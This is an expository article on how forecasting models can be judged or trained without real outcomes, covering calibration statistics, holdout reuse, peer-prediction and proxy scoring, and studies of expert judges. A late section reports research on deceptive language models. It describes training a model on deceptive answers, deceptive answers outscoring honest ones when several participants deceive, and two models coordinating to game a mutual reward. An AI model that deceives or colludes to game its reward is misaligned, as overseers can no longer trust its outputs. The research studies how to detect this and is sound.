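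Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's accuracy by ten points. In yes-or-no tasks, a judge can even rank models that are better than it in the reverse order of their accuracy. This happens if every model is right wherever the judge is right, because the judge then marks each further correct answer as a mistake. Expert agreement could mislead in the same way once forecasting models become better than the experts, which is when developers would most like to rank them.

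### Recalibrating a finished model

A developer can adjust the forecasts afterward without changing the training. The obvious method is to group forecasts by probability and replace each with the share of that group's outcomes that were yes. But 50 outcomes split into ten groups leave only five per group, which gives a standard error of about 20 percentage points at a forecast of 70%.

With so few outcomes, it is safer to estimate one or two numbers for all the forecasts together. One common choice is a constant shift in the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A shift that turns 35% into 30% also turns 80% into 76% and 5% into 4%, and it can't push a forecast below zero. But a single shift moves every forecast in the same direction. If the experts overestimate the chance of wars and underestimate the chance of election upsets, the developer needs two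 corrections, each estimated from its own outcomes.

Recalibration also can't add information that the forecasts lack. *Calibeating* (2022) divides the Brier score into a calibration part, which recalibration can improve, and a refinement part, which measures how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. If a forecaster gives a town's average chance of rain every day, recalibrating those forecasts won't show which days will be wet.

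### How many outcomes a check needs

When the true chance is near 30%, the average of 50 outcomes has a standard error of √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 points, which is too large to reliably reveal a 5-point bias. For the bias to equal two standard errors, the developer needs 4 × 0.21/0.05² = 336 outcomes. Even then, a test with a two-standard-error threshold would miss it about half the time. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), a study of leaderboards for time-series models, uses a stricter and more common standard, under which a true difference must be large enough for a test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time.

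| Shared error | Outcomes for two standard errors | Outcomes for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84 | 165 |
| 5 points | 336 | 660 |
| 2 points | 2,100 | 4,100 |
| 1 point | 8,400 | 16,500 |

Detecting a bias takes fewer outcomes when the questions have more predictable answers. In the pool of questions with probabilities of 10% and 90%, detecting a bias of 5 percentage points at two standard errors takes 144 outcomes.

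All these figures assume the events are unrelated. If the questions come in groups of ten, with each group depending on a single election, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 336 to about 940. The leaderboard study handles this by treating each data source, rather than each test item, as the unit of sampling.

A weak correlation among all the questions limits accuracy more than a strong one within small groups. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.05, any number of them gives less information than 20 independent outcomes, and the standard error never falls below 10 points. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the result of the 2024 American election affected many questions about 2025. They recommend testing over several separate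 periods, with forecast dates far enough apart that the same uncertain event doesn't affect all of them.

Mistakes in recording outcomes matter most for rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI system with a search tool resolved the questions. If 3% of answers are reversed, events with a true chance of 1% will appear to happen 3.9% of the time. A careful auditor would then conclude that the experts' correct forecasts of 1% were far too low.

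### Choosing a model and deciding when to stop

Models being compared should answer the same questions, because they then share much of the luck in their scores. Suppose the true chance is 30% on each of 100 questions, and one model always says 30% while the other always says 20%. A developer who treats their average scores as independent gets a standard error of 0.033 for the difference. Calculating it from the differences on each question gives 0.009. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also compares models question by question, resampling the differences 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

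*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives an upper limit for the standard error of the difference in Brier score between two sets of forecasts, which is the typical distance between the forecasts divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the forecasts are about 10 points apart on 100 questions, luck is an unlikely explanation only when the Brier scores differ by more than 0.02, which is ten times the margin by which the author won one tournament.

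Smaller differences take many more outcomes to establish. It takes 1,344 outcomes to show, at two standard errors, that an unbiased model has a better Brier score than one whose forecasts are 5 percentage points too high, while detecting the bias itself takes 336. But a developer who must pick one of the two models doesn't need proof. The unbiased model will have the better score about 65% of the time with 50 outcomes and 84% of the time with 336.

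Picking from many models is riskier. If 20 equally good models have scores that vary independently by 0.01 through luck, the best will look about 0.019 better than it is. Paleka and colleagues add that picking the top scorer tends to reward overconfidence. A model that treats one election result as certain, and adjusts all its other forecasts to match, has an equally good chance of finishing first or last.

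Choosing when to stop training is also a way of choosing a model, since each saved checkpoint is a candidate. Lee and colleagues recommend early stopping for models trained on outcomes, because long training can push forecasts toward 0% and 100%. A model trained on expert labels could average out the experts' noise at first but later learn the errors they share. The image-recognition student models in Oh and colleagues' work similarly lost some of their early gains.

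A small check set can only roughly identify the best point to stop training. If further training reduces a model's error from five percentage points to three, its expected Brier score improves by 0.0016. With 50 outcomes, the standard error of the measured change is 0.0026, which is larger than the improvement. A developer would do better to compare a few widely spaced stages of training than to check every stage and pick the one with the lowest Brier score.

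### How a check set wears out

Each decision based on a check set passes some information about its answers into the model, which can quickly make the check score misleading. For example, suppose a check set has 50 resolved questions that were true coin flips, so the best possible forecast is 50% and the expected Brier score is 0.25. A developer tries 100 adjustments, each of which raises or lowers every forecast by one percentage point according to some irrelevant feature of the wording. The developer flips the direction of any adjustment that worsens the check score, then applies all 100 together. The check score improves to about 0.16, while the expected score on new questions worsens to 0.26.

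*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual corrections for multiple tests don't solve the problem because they assume a list of tests fixed in advance, whereas developers choose the next test after seeing the last result. Repeatedly checking a stopping condition has the same effect.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the check set. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the check set, the program only confirms the match. Otherwise, it returns the check-set result with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the check set, as long as the number of mismatches stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) argues that someone who tries many bad ideas would soon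 exceed the limit. The guarantees are also of little use with only 50 outcomes.

Forecasting offers an easier solution because new outcomes keep arriving. A developer can make all choices using questions resolved by the end of June, then audit the finished model on questions that resolve in July, using forecasts recorded before they resolve. This keeps the audit set unused until every choice has been made.

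If the same outcomes must both train a model and correct its errors, the developer can rotate which ones are used for each purpose. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labeled data into parts, train a model on all but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They found that this consistently gave more precise results than setting aside one fixed portion for training.

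### Which questions to check first

Some outcomes take a lot of work to find, such as reading court records or interviewing officials. If a developer can check only some of them, the most useful checks are those where the outcome is likely to differ greatly from the expert label. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that each item's chance of selection should be proportional to the expected size of the error that remains after the easily obtained prediction is taken into account.

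Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 1% and half have a true chance of 50%. The best plan uses about 83 of every 100 checks on the 50% questions, because their outcomes vary most. With this plan, 100 checks estimate the average as precisely as about 145 checks split equally. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a question with a one-in-five chance of being checked counts five times.

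The plan's weakness is that someone has to guess where the experts' errors are. If the guess is based on the experts' own probabilities, very few checks will go to questions on which they are confidently wrong. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues select some questions purely at random, so every question has a chance of being checked. This is especially valuable for rare disasters, where an expert who says 1% when the true probability is 5% has made a serious mistake, even though the difference is only four percentage points.

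### Questions that can't resolve in time

Developers usually have to use whichever outcomes arrive first. Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that resolved and unresolved questions are random draws from the same pool, and they rarely are. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a true chance of 30% spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about 30 will have resolved, all of them yes, because a question can't resolve no until the ten years are up. Judged on those 30 questions alone, experts who correctly said 30% will appear to have given probabilities that were far too low.

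Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting data set, and 10% in another, had resolved early, so a model that knew the test date could deduce the answer. For example, a model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could deduce that the answer was no, because a yes could not have been verified until 2026. Their rule is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the test date.

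Uneven resolution is less harmful when it depends on something the developer can observe. Suppose 500 questions concern the economy and 500 concern wars. By the time of the check, 80% of the economic questions have resolved but only 20% of the war questions have. The experts are unbiased on the economy and 10 points too high on wars. A plain average over the 500 resolved questions puts their error at 2 points, but the true figure for all 1,000 is 5. Counting each economic outcome 1.25 times and each war outcome five times gives the correct figure of 5, though the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 320 equally weighted outcomes.

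Weighting each resolved question by the inverse of its chance of resolving in time works only if, within each topic, that chance doesn't depend on the question's answer. Courts checking their bail decisions face the same difficulty, because they never learn what the people they jailed would have done. The weights also become unmanageable as the chance of resolving shrinks. A question with a 1% chance of resolving by the check date would count a hundred times, so one lucky outcome could determine the result. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove a limit on the variance of their estimate that grows in inverse proportion to the smallest chance of selection.

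Weighting cannot make up for outcomes that have no chance of being observed. No question about the state of the world in 2040 can resolve by 2027, and a question about whether a war will begin by 2040 can resolve by 2027 only as yes. However many outcomes the developer collects from short-range questions, it can apply a correction from them to the distant questions only by assuming that the experts make the same errors at both horizons.

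## Scoring forecasters by how well they predict each other

When no outcome is available, an organizer can pay forecasters based on how their answers compare with one another. The simplest method is a bonus for giving the same answer as someone else. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game in which two players labeled the same picture and scored when their labels matched. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the method's weakness with a picture of a lynx. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. The bonus therefore encourages people to report common knowledge and leave out what others are unlikely to know.

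### Predicting a peer's answer

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better payment, called *peer prediction*. Suppose two analysts both initially give a war a 10% chance, then study separate evidence. Each analyst's evidence looks alarming 80% of the time if war is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. An analyst with alarming evidence should raise the chance of war to 31%, but should put the chance that the other analyst's evidence is also alarming at only 38%. A bonus for matching would therefore encourage that analyst to falsely report "calm".

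Under peer prediction, the organizer turns each analyst's report into a forecast of what the other analyst will report, and pays the analyst according to that forecast's Brier score. A report of "alarming" becomes a 38% chance that the other analyst reports "alarming", and a report of "calm" becomes a 22% chance of the same. Because the Brier score is proper, an analyst expects the best score when the organizer enters the probability the analyst believes, which only an honest report achieves. For the analyst with alarming evidence, the expected penalty is 0.237 for honesty and 0.265 for lying.

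Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. But the organizer must know all the probabilities in the example, and the analysts must agree with them. Another equilibrium is for both analysts to always report "calm", which gives each a penalty of 0.047, a quarter of the average penalty for honesty. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites an experiment in which people settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one.

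Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) does not require the organizer to know the probabilities. Respondents give an answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. Part of the payment depends on the accuracy of those predictions. The rest is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual share of respondents who gave the same answer and the geometric mean of the predicted shares, so it rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Analysts with alarming evidence expect 38% of the others to have it too, and those with calm evidence expect 22%. Analysts with alarming evidence therefore expect the average prediction for "alarming" to be too low. In a very large group, they can expect a score of 0.13 for reporting "alarming" and −0.31 for reporting "calm".

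This argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same probabilities and differ only in their evidence. In Liu and Chen's comparison across several sets of human judgments, truth-serum scores generally did not rank people by their accuracy.

### Using the crowd in place of the outcome

*Proxy scoring* replaces the outcome with an estimate, such as the crowd's average forecast, so that forecasters can get a score immediately. If the penalty is the squared distance from the proxy, forecasters do best by reporting the value they expect the proxy to have. Similarly, a model trained on expert labels with this penalty does best by learning the average label. A forecaster's best answer matches their honest forecast only if they believe the proxy is unbiased. Someone who believes the chance is 30% but expects the crowd's average to be 35% gets the best expected score by answering 35%.

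ForecastBench scores unresolved market questions with a proxy score, and a training reward for matching expert labels is also a proxy score. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in data from a large geopolitical tournament, proxy scores were competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions. This fits the earlier calculation that outcomes are the noisier labels in small samples.

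Lehmann reviews two experiments with payments of this kind. In one, on unlikely events, proxy scores improved accuracy about as much as Brier scores did. In the other, people predicted box-office revenues in Australia. They beat random guessing on questions where their pay depended on the median guess, but they were much more accurate on other questions where it depended on the real revenues. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

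Lehmann also points out that even a small chance of an outcome check makes honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose an organizer will check a random tenth of the questions and pay only on those, by Brier score. The expected payment is a tenth of what it would be if every question were checked, so the same forecast maximizes it. Forecasters don't need to guess what others will do. The random choice is important because questions that happen to resolve early are not a fair sample. The payment also has to be worth something when it arrives. For example, an adviser who won't be paid if their employer goes bankrupt has an incentive to report a zero chance of bankruptcy.

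### Correcting a label with known error rates

A developer can correct a biased proxy if they know its error rates. Suppose a panel labels each question yes or no, missing a true yes with probability *e*₁ and giving a false yes with probability *e*₀. If *e*₁ is 20% and *e*₀ is 10%, the panel will label 10.7% of questions yes when the true rate is 1%. A model trained on those labels would overestimate the risk more than tenfold.

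Liu and Chen's *surrogate scoring*, which they later developed further with Wang, adjusts the score to remove this bias. Let *S*₁ be the Brier score that a forecast would receive if the answer were yes, and *S*₀ the score if it were no. The developer needs a score φ₁ for a yes label and φ₀ for a no label that satisfy

(1 − *e*₁)φ₁ + *e*₁φ₀ = *S*₁

*e*₀φ₁ + (1 − *e*₀)φ₀ = *S*₀.

The left side of each equation is the average surrogate score for one true answer, so the equations require that average to equal the true score. Their solution is

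φ₁ = [(1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

φ₀ = [(1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

For a forecast of 30%, *S*₁ is 0.49 and *S*₀ is 0.09, which gives φ₁ = 0.604 and φ₀ = 0.033. If the true answer is yes, the average surrogate score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49. If it is no, the average is 0.1 × 0.604 + 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.09. The expected surrogate score therefore equals the expected Brier score, so forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

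The correction adds noise. With these error rates and a true chance of 30%, surrogate scores need about twice as many questions as scores from real outcomes to reach the same precision. If both error rates were 40%, they would need about 30 times as many.

A small set of outcomes can be enough to estimate the error rates. Suppose 100 questions have resolved, 30 yes and 70 no, and the panel wrongly said no to 6 of the 30 and wrongly said yes to 7 of the 70. The estimates are then 20% for *e*₁ and 10% for *e*₀, with standard errors of about 7 and 4 points. If the estimate of *e*₀ were one standard error too high, the model would learn to predict 26% when the true chance was 30%. For events with a 1% chance, 100 outcomes would include only about one yes, far too few to estimate *e*₁.

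The derivation also fails if the error rates depend on the question. Suppose half the questions are about recessions, which the panel often misses, and half are about wars, which it predicts too often. A model that gets the surrogate score with average error rates learns

(share of yes labels − *e*₀) / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

| Topic | True chance | Missed yes | False yes | Share of yes labels | Forecast learned |
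|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recessions | 30% | 40% | 0% | 18% | 11% |
| Wars | 30% | 0% | 20% | 44% | 49% |
| Both together | 30% | 20% | 10% | 31% | 30% |

The average forecast is exactly right, so checking outcomes across the whole pool would show no bias, even though the forecasts on both topics are off by almost 20 points. Using a separate error rate for each topic would solve the problem, but the developer would need to know which topics differ and have enough outcomes for each.

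Liu and Chen can also estimate the error rates without any outcomes, using how often one forecaster says yes, how often two both say yes, and how often three all say yes. The organizer only needs to know whether more than half the events happen, because the same pattern would appear if everyone reversed their answers. But the calculation assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the outcome. If three forecasters copy the same newspaper, they always agree, and the equations give error rates of zero no matter how often the newspaper is wrong.

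In judgments about skin lesions, people missed 29% of true cases and gave false alarms on 43% of the others, but the method estimated these rates at 13% and 29%. Shared mistakes would produce underestimates like these. The estimates were much closer for questions about US state capitals. In a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical events, the scores tracked people's true Brier scores well. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scores to weight each person's forecast of whether a scientific claim will replicate.

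### Markets that close without an answer

Another way to pay forecasters is to compare them with someone who has more information. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from *a* to *b* receives

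*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 50% gains 0.17 if the market closes at 60% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 20%.

The final few forecasters receive a flat fee because they could otherwise profit from exaggerating. The payment is larger when two confident forecasts agree than when two uncertain ones do, so a forecaster near the end might try to push the last person toward certainty. Earlier forecasters have little to gain from this, since the evidence that arrives after them outweighs their influence. Their best guess of the final forecast is their own current belief, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to keep repeating the previous forecast, but that pays nothing.

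The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, start with the same probabilities, and hold evidence that is independent given the outcome. If they all read the same misleading report, the last forecast will contain its error, and the market will pay forecasters for moving toward that error. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Reciprocal scoring

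Lehmann concludes that the experimental evidence for payment schemes that don't use outcomes is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, partly because most are so hard to explain to participants. *Reciprocal scoring* is easier to explain. The organizer pays people for how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this kind of scoring on questions that would soon resolve. On June 4 and 5, 2021, they asked 1,479 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including Covid-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They excluded 195 people, mostly for failing attention checks, rushing or giving impossible answers. The other 1,284 had been randomly assigned to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for the best Brier scores. Another could win the same prizes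 for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third, a control group, could win them by lottery.

For each quantity, participants forecast the median and four other percentiles. The table shows each group's typical error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error across all five percentiles | Typical time spent |
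|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On median forecasts, the main measure, reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control condition (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly from Brier scoring (p = 0.40). Across all five percentiles, it did worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). Rewarding people for matching good forecasters therefore achieved most, and possibly all, of the benefit of rewarding them for being right.

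Participants were predicting a separate panel with a proven record, so, as Lehmann points out, this was not a test of two groups predicting each other. Participants may have treated the panel's forecasts as close to the truth, and the panel members were competing for prizes based on outcomes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on strong expert labels than for schemes in which everyone's reward depends on everyone else.

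In the second study, two teams did predict each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the teams estimated American deaths from Covid-19 under current policy, then under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median.

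The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save more than 40,000 lives that year. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize. Nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done, but Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. The teams expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. Consistent with this, a study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on gatherings of more than 30 were among the least effective measures. The teams considered a stay-at-home order the best single policy, but several other studies found only weak evidence for such orders. However, the order in the question was stricter than most real ones.

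The forecasts under current policy did resolve. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the forecast was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two results from one pandemic can't establish how good the forecasters were, and the 2020 figure was within the range they considered possible. But no one could have told from the teams' agreement that both forecasts were much too low.

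### When everyone settles on the wrong answer

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters rewarded for matching each other could settle on a careless answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Each is an equilibrium, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

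They reply that one conscientious forecaster can rule out the lazy answers. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will always do the modeling, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same number, only a forecast of 500 million can win. Organizers can encourage careful work by recruiting people with strong records, requiring visible contributions to team discussions and hiding who is on the other team. Large teams also give people a reason to use obscure information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%.

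This reply depends on the all-or-nothing prize. The pandemic study instead paid people more the closer their predictions were to the other team's median, which one person in a dozen can't move. If eleven people answer 100 million and Anna answers 500 million, the median is still 100 million, so that remains the best prediction. The quick answer keeps paying until about half the team does the modeling.

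Forecasters in the study seem to have mostly reported what they believed. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterward, twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by only about 15% on average. These answers ease concerns about laziness and manipulation, but not about sincere mistakes. If careful modeling leads everyone to 500 million because all the models share a false assumption, reciprocal scoring will still reward them. This matters most for questions about the distant future, for which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method.

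Two models that learn from each other can coordinate their answers, whereas a model trained on a fixed set of expert labels can't coordinate with the experts because its answers don't change the labels. If each model is rewarded only for how close its forecast is to the other's, both can get a perfect score by answering 50% to every question.

### Peer prediction between language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) avoids that problem by rewarding an answer for how much it helps predict another model's answer. A small scoring model estimates the probability of the second model's answer from the question alone, then again after reading the first model's answer. The first model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. Two models that always answer 50% would score zero, because their answers are already predictable. If all the models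 start with the same probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium that gives every participant the highest expected payoff.

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and the training did not use the answer key. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct verdicts from a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well. The experiment shows that the method can restore abilities a model already had, which is easier than teaching it something new.

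The method was also good at detecting deception by much stronger models. Judges asked directly about the quality of answers did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100. But in groups of four with a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller scoring model, honest answers still scored better when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

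A high score was weak evidence that an individual answer was correct. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 when the scoring model had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues also compared average scores with average accuracy and found a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. The general knowledge result is discouraging for forecasting, which depends heavily on knowledge of the world.

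In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families answered mathematics problems in turn. The last model saw the others' answers before giving its own, which became the reference. The training procedure measured how much each earlier answer helped to predict the reference, and made larger updates for answers that helped less. After five rounds, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, although training used no answer key. The main experiments did not include deceptive models.

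It is not clear why this works, because the earlier models train on their own answers, so the largest updates reinforce the answers that were least useful for predicting the reference. Feng and colleagues report that neither ordinary self-training nor majority-vote labels explain the gains. The models do take turns in the final position, where they learn from the combined answer.

Neither paper tested forecasts. Correct answers to a mathematics problem match, while wrong ones can differ in many ways, so an answer that helps predict another model's answer is more likely to be right. But two models that have read the same news can give the same wrong forecast for the same reason, and each forecast will then predict the other very well.

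## Records that hold both expert judgments and real outcomes

For about a century, researchers have fitted statistical models to experts' judgments and compared the models' predictions with what happened. These models are much simpler than a language model, but like forecasting models trained on expert agreement, they learn from experts' answers instead of outcomes. Where researchers also know the true answers, they can see which of the experts' errors the model repeats and which it avoids.

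### The corn judges

In 1923, Henry Wallace, a future vice president of the United States, used ratings of corn to argue that researchers could study jobs involving thought as systematically as manual work. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the record that Wallace relied on. A researcher named Hughes had asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn in order to predict the size of the crop, then fitted an equation to the ratings of a typical judge. Such an equation is a *model of the judge*, meaning a statistical model fitted to an expert's judgments and not to outcomes. Researchers also call the technique judgmental bootstrapping. The model gives each *cue*, or piece of information, a weight:

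rating = *a* + *b*₁ × (first cue) + *b*₂ × (second cue) + …

The judges agreed substantially with one another, and the model closely matched their ratings but correlated only weakly with actual yield. The model also showed that the judges gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

Hughes did not report how well the ratings predicted yield, and the model's failure doesn't show that the ratings failed too. If the model had a correlation of 0.9 with the ratings and 0.2 with yield, the ratings could have a correlation with yield as high as 0.61, if everything the judges noticed beyond the model's cues was perfectly related to yield. Other evidence makes a correlation that high unlikely. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found no useful relation between yield and an ear's length, weight or number of rows of kernels. Only its circumference was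 significantly related to yield. They concluded that neither a judge at a corn show nor a farmer could pick out high-yielding seed ears by their appearance.

Averaging can't remove a preference that all the judges share. Suppose yield depends on one visible feature, but each judge gives that feature a weight of 0.6 and gives a weight of 0.8 to an irrelevant feature uncorrelated with it. Each judge's rule has a correlation of 0.6 with the best rule. If ten judges each favor a different irrelevant feature, the average of their ratings has a correlation of 0.92 with the best rule. If all ten favor the same irrelevant feature, such as length, the correlation stays at 0.6, even though the judges agree more.

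### The lens model equation

Psychologists analyze such records with the lens model, which they owe to Egon Brunswik. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe it as a framework for studying how people use cues to infer something unknown, as when a forecaster uses today's temperature to predict tomorrow's weather. The researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the outcomes and one that predicts the expert's judgments. The judge's accuracy is then

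*r* = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²).

Every term is a correlation:

- *r* is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ measures how predictable the outcomes are. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them.
- *R*ₛ measures the judge's consistency. It is the correlation between the judgments and the model of the judge.
- *G* measures how well the judge weights the cues. It is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and equals 1 if the judge's relative weights are exactly right.
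- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the judgments and the outcomes that the formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge uses valid information that the formulas miss, such as an unrecorded cue or a telling combination of cues.

The equation has two terms because each formula splits its target into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. Neither remainder is correlated with any weighted sum of the cues, so the judgment and the outcome can correlate only through their two weighted sums or through their two remainders. Replacing the judge with the model discards the judge's remainder, which leaves an accuracy of *G*·*R*ₑ.

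Suppose *G* is 0.9, *R*ₑ is 0.6, *R*ₛ is 0.7 and *C* is 0.1. The first term is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, and the second is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.057, so the judge's accuracy is about 0.44. The model of the judge reaches 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and a formula fitted to the outcomes would reach 0.6. The model does better than the judge because it always gives the same answer to the same evidence, but it still uses the judge's faulty weights.

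The judge wins if the valid information in the remainder is worth more than the inconsistency costs, which happens when

*C* > *G*·*R*ₑ / √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √((1 − *R*ₛ) / (1 + *R*ₛ)).

In this example, *C* would have to exceed 0.28. The threshold is lower if the judge is more consistent or weights the cues badly, or if the recorded cues predict the outcome poorly.

Correlations don't detect constant errors, which matter in forecasting. If an expert adds ten percentage points to every forecast, no term in the equation changes. A study of this kind can therefore show that experts rely on the wrong evidence, but not that they share a constant error, which a calibration check on resolved questions can detect.

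### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) made the comparison missing from the corn record. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality test. Goldberg used the patients' hospital and clinic diagnoses, either psychotic or neurotic, as the outcomes. For each psychologist, he then fitted a model that predicted the ratings from the 11 MMPI scores.

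The models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated in 86% of comparisons, though the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients' cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modeling a single one. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model fitted to that average had a correlation of 0.33. The lens model equation explains why the model did worse than the ratings it was fitted to, and why the same happened by a larger margin among 181 patients in one of Goldberg's seven samples. The last column gives the value of *C* that the judge needs to outperform the model.

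| Judge and patients | *G* | *R*ₑ | *R*ₛ | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy | *C* | *C* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist, all 861 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Average of 29, all 861 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Typical psychologist, sample of 181 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Averaging had removed most of the inconsistency, so a model of the average could improve on it only slightly. In the sample of 181, the psychologists weighted the scores very badly, but their ratings contained some valid information that a linear formula missed.

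The table also suggests that the psychologists shared many of the same errors. If their mistakes in weighting the scores had been independent, averaging the judgments of 29 psychologists would have raised *G* from 0.68 to about 0.98, but it rose only to 0.72. Most of the misweighting was therefore common to the group, perhaps because they had learned the same lore about the test. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model will use a poor strategy if the judges share misconceptions about the evidence. His outcomes were themselves clinical diagnoses, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the psychologists shared with the hospitals.

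A few known outcomes would have improved accuracy more than any model of the judges. A simple formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others correlated 0.44 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist and 0.43 for the best model of a psychologist. By a standard approximation for regression with 11 cues, a formula fitted to about 45 known diagnoses would be as accurate as the typical model of a psychologist, and one fitted to about 70 would match the average of all 29.

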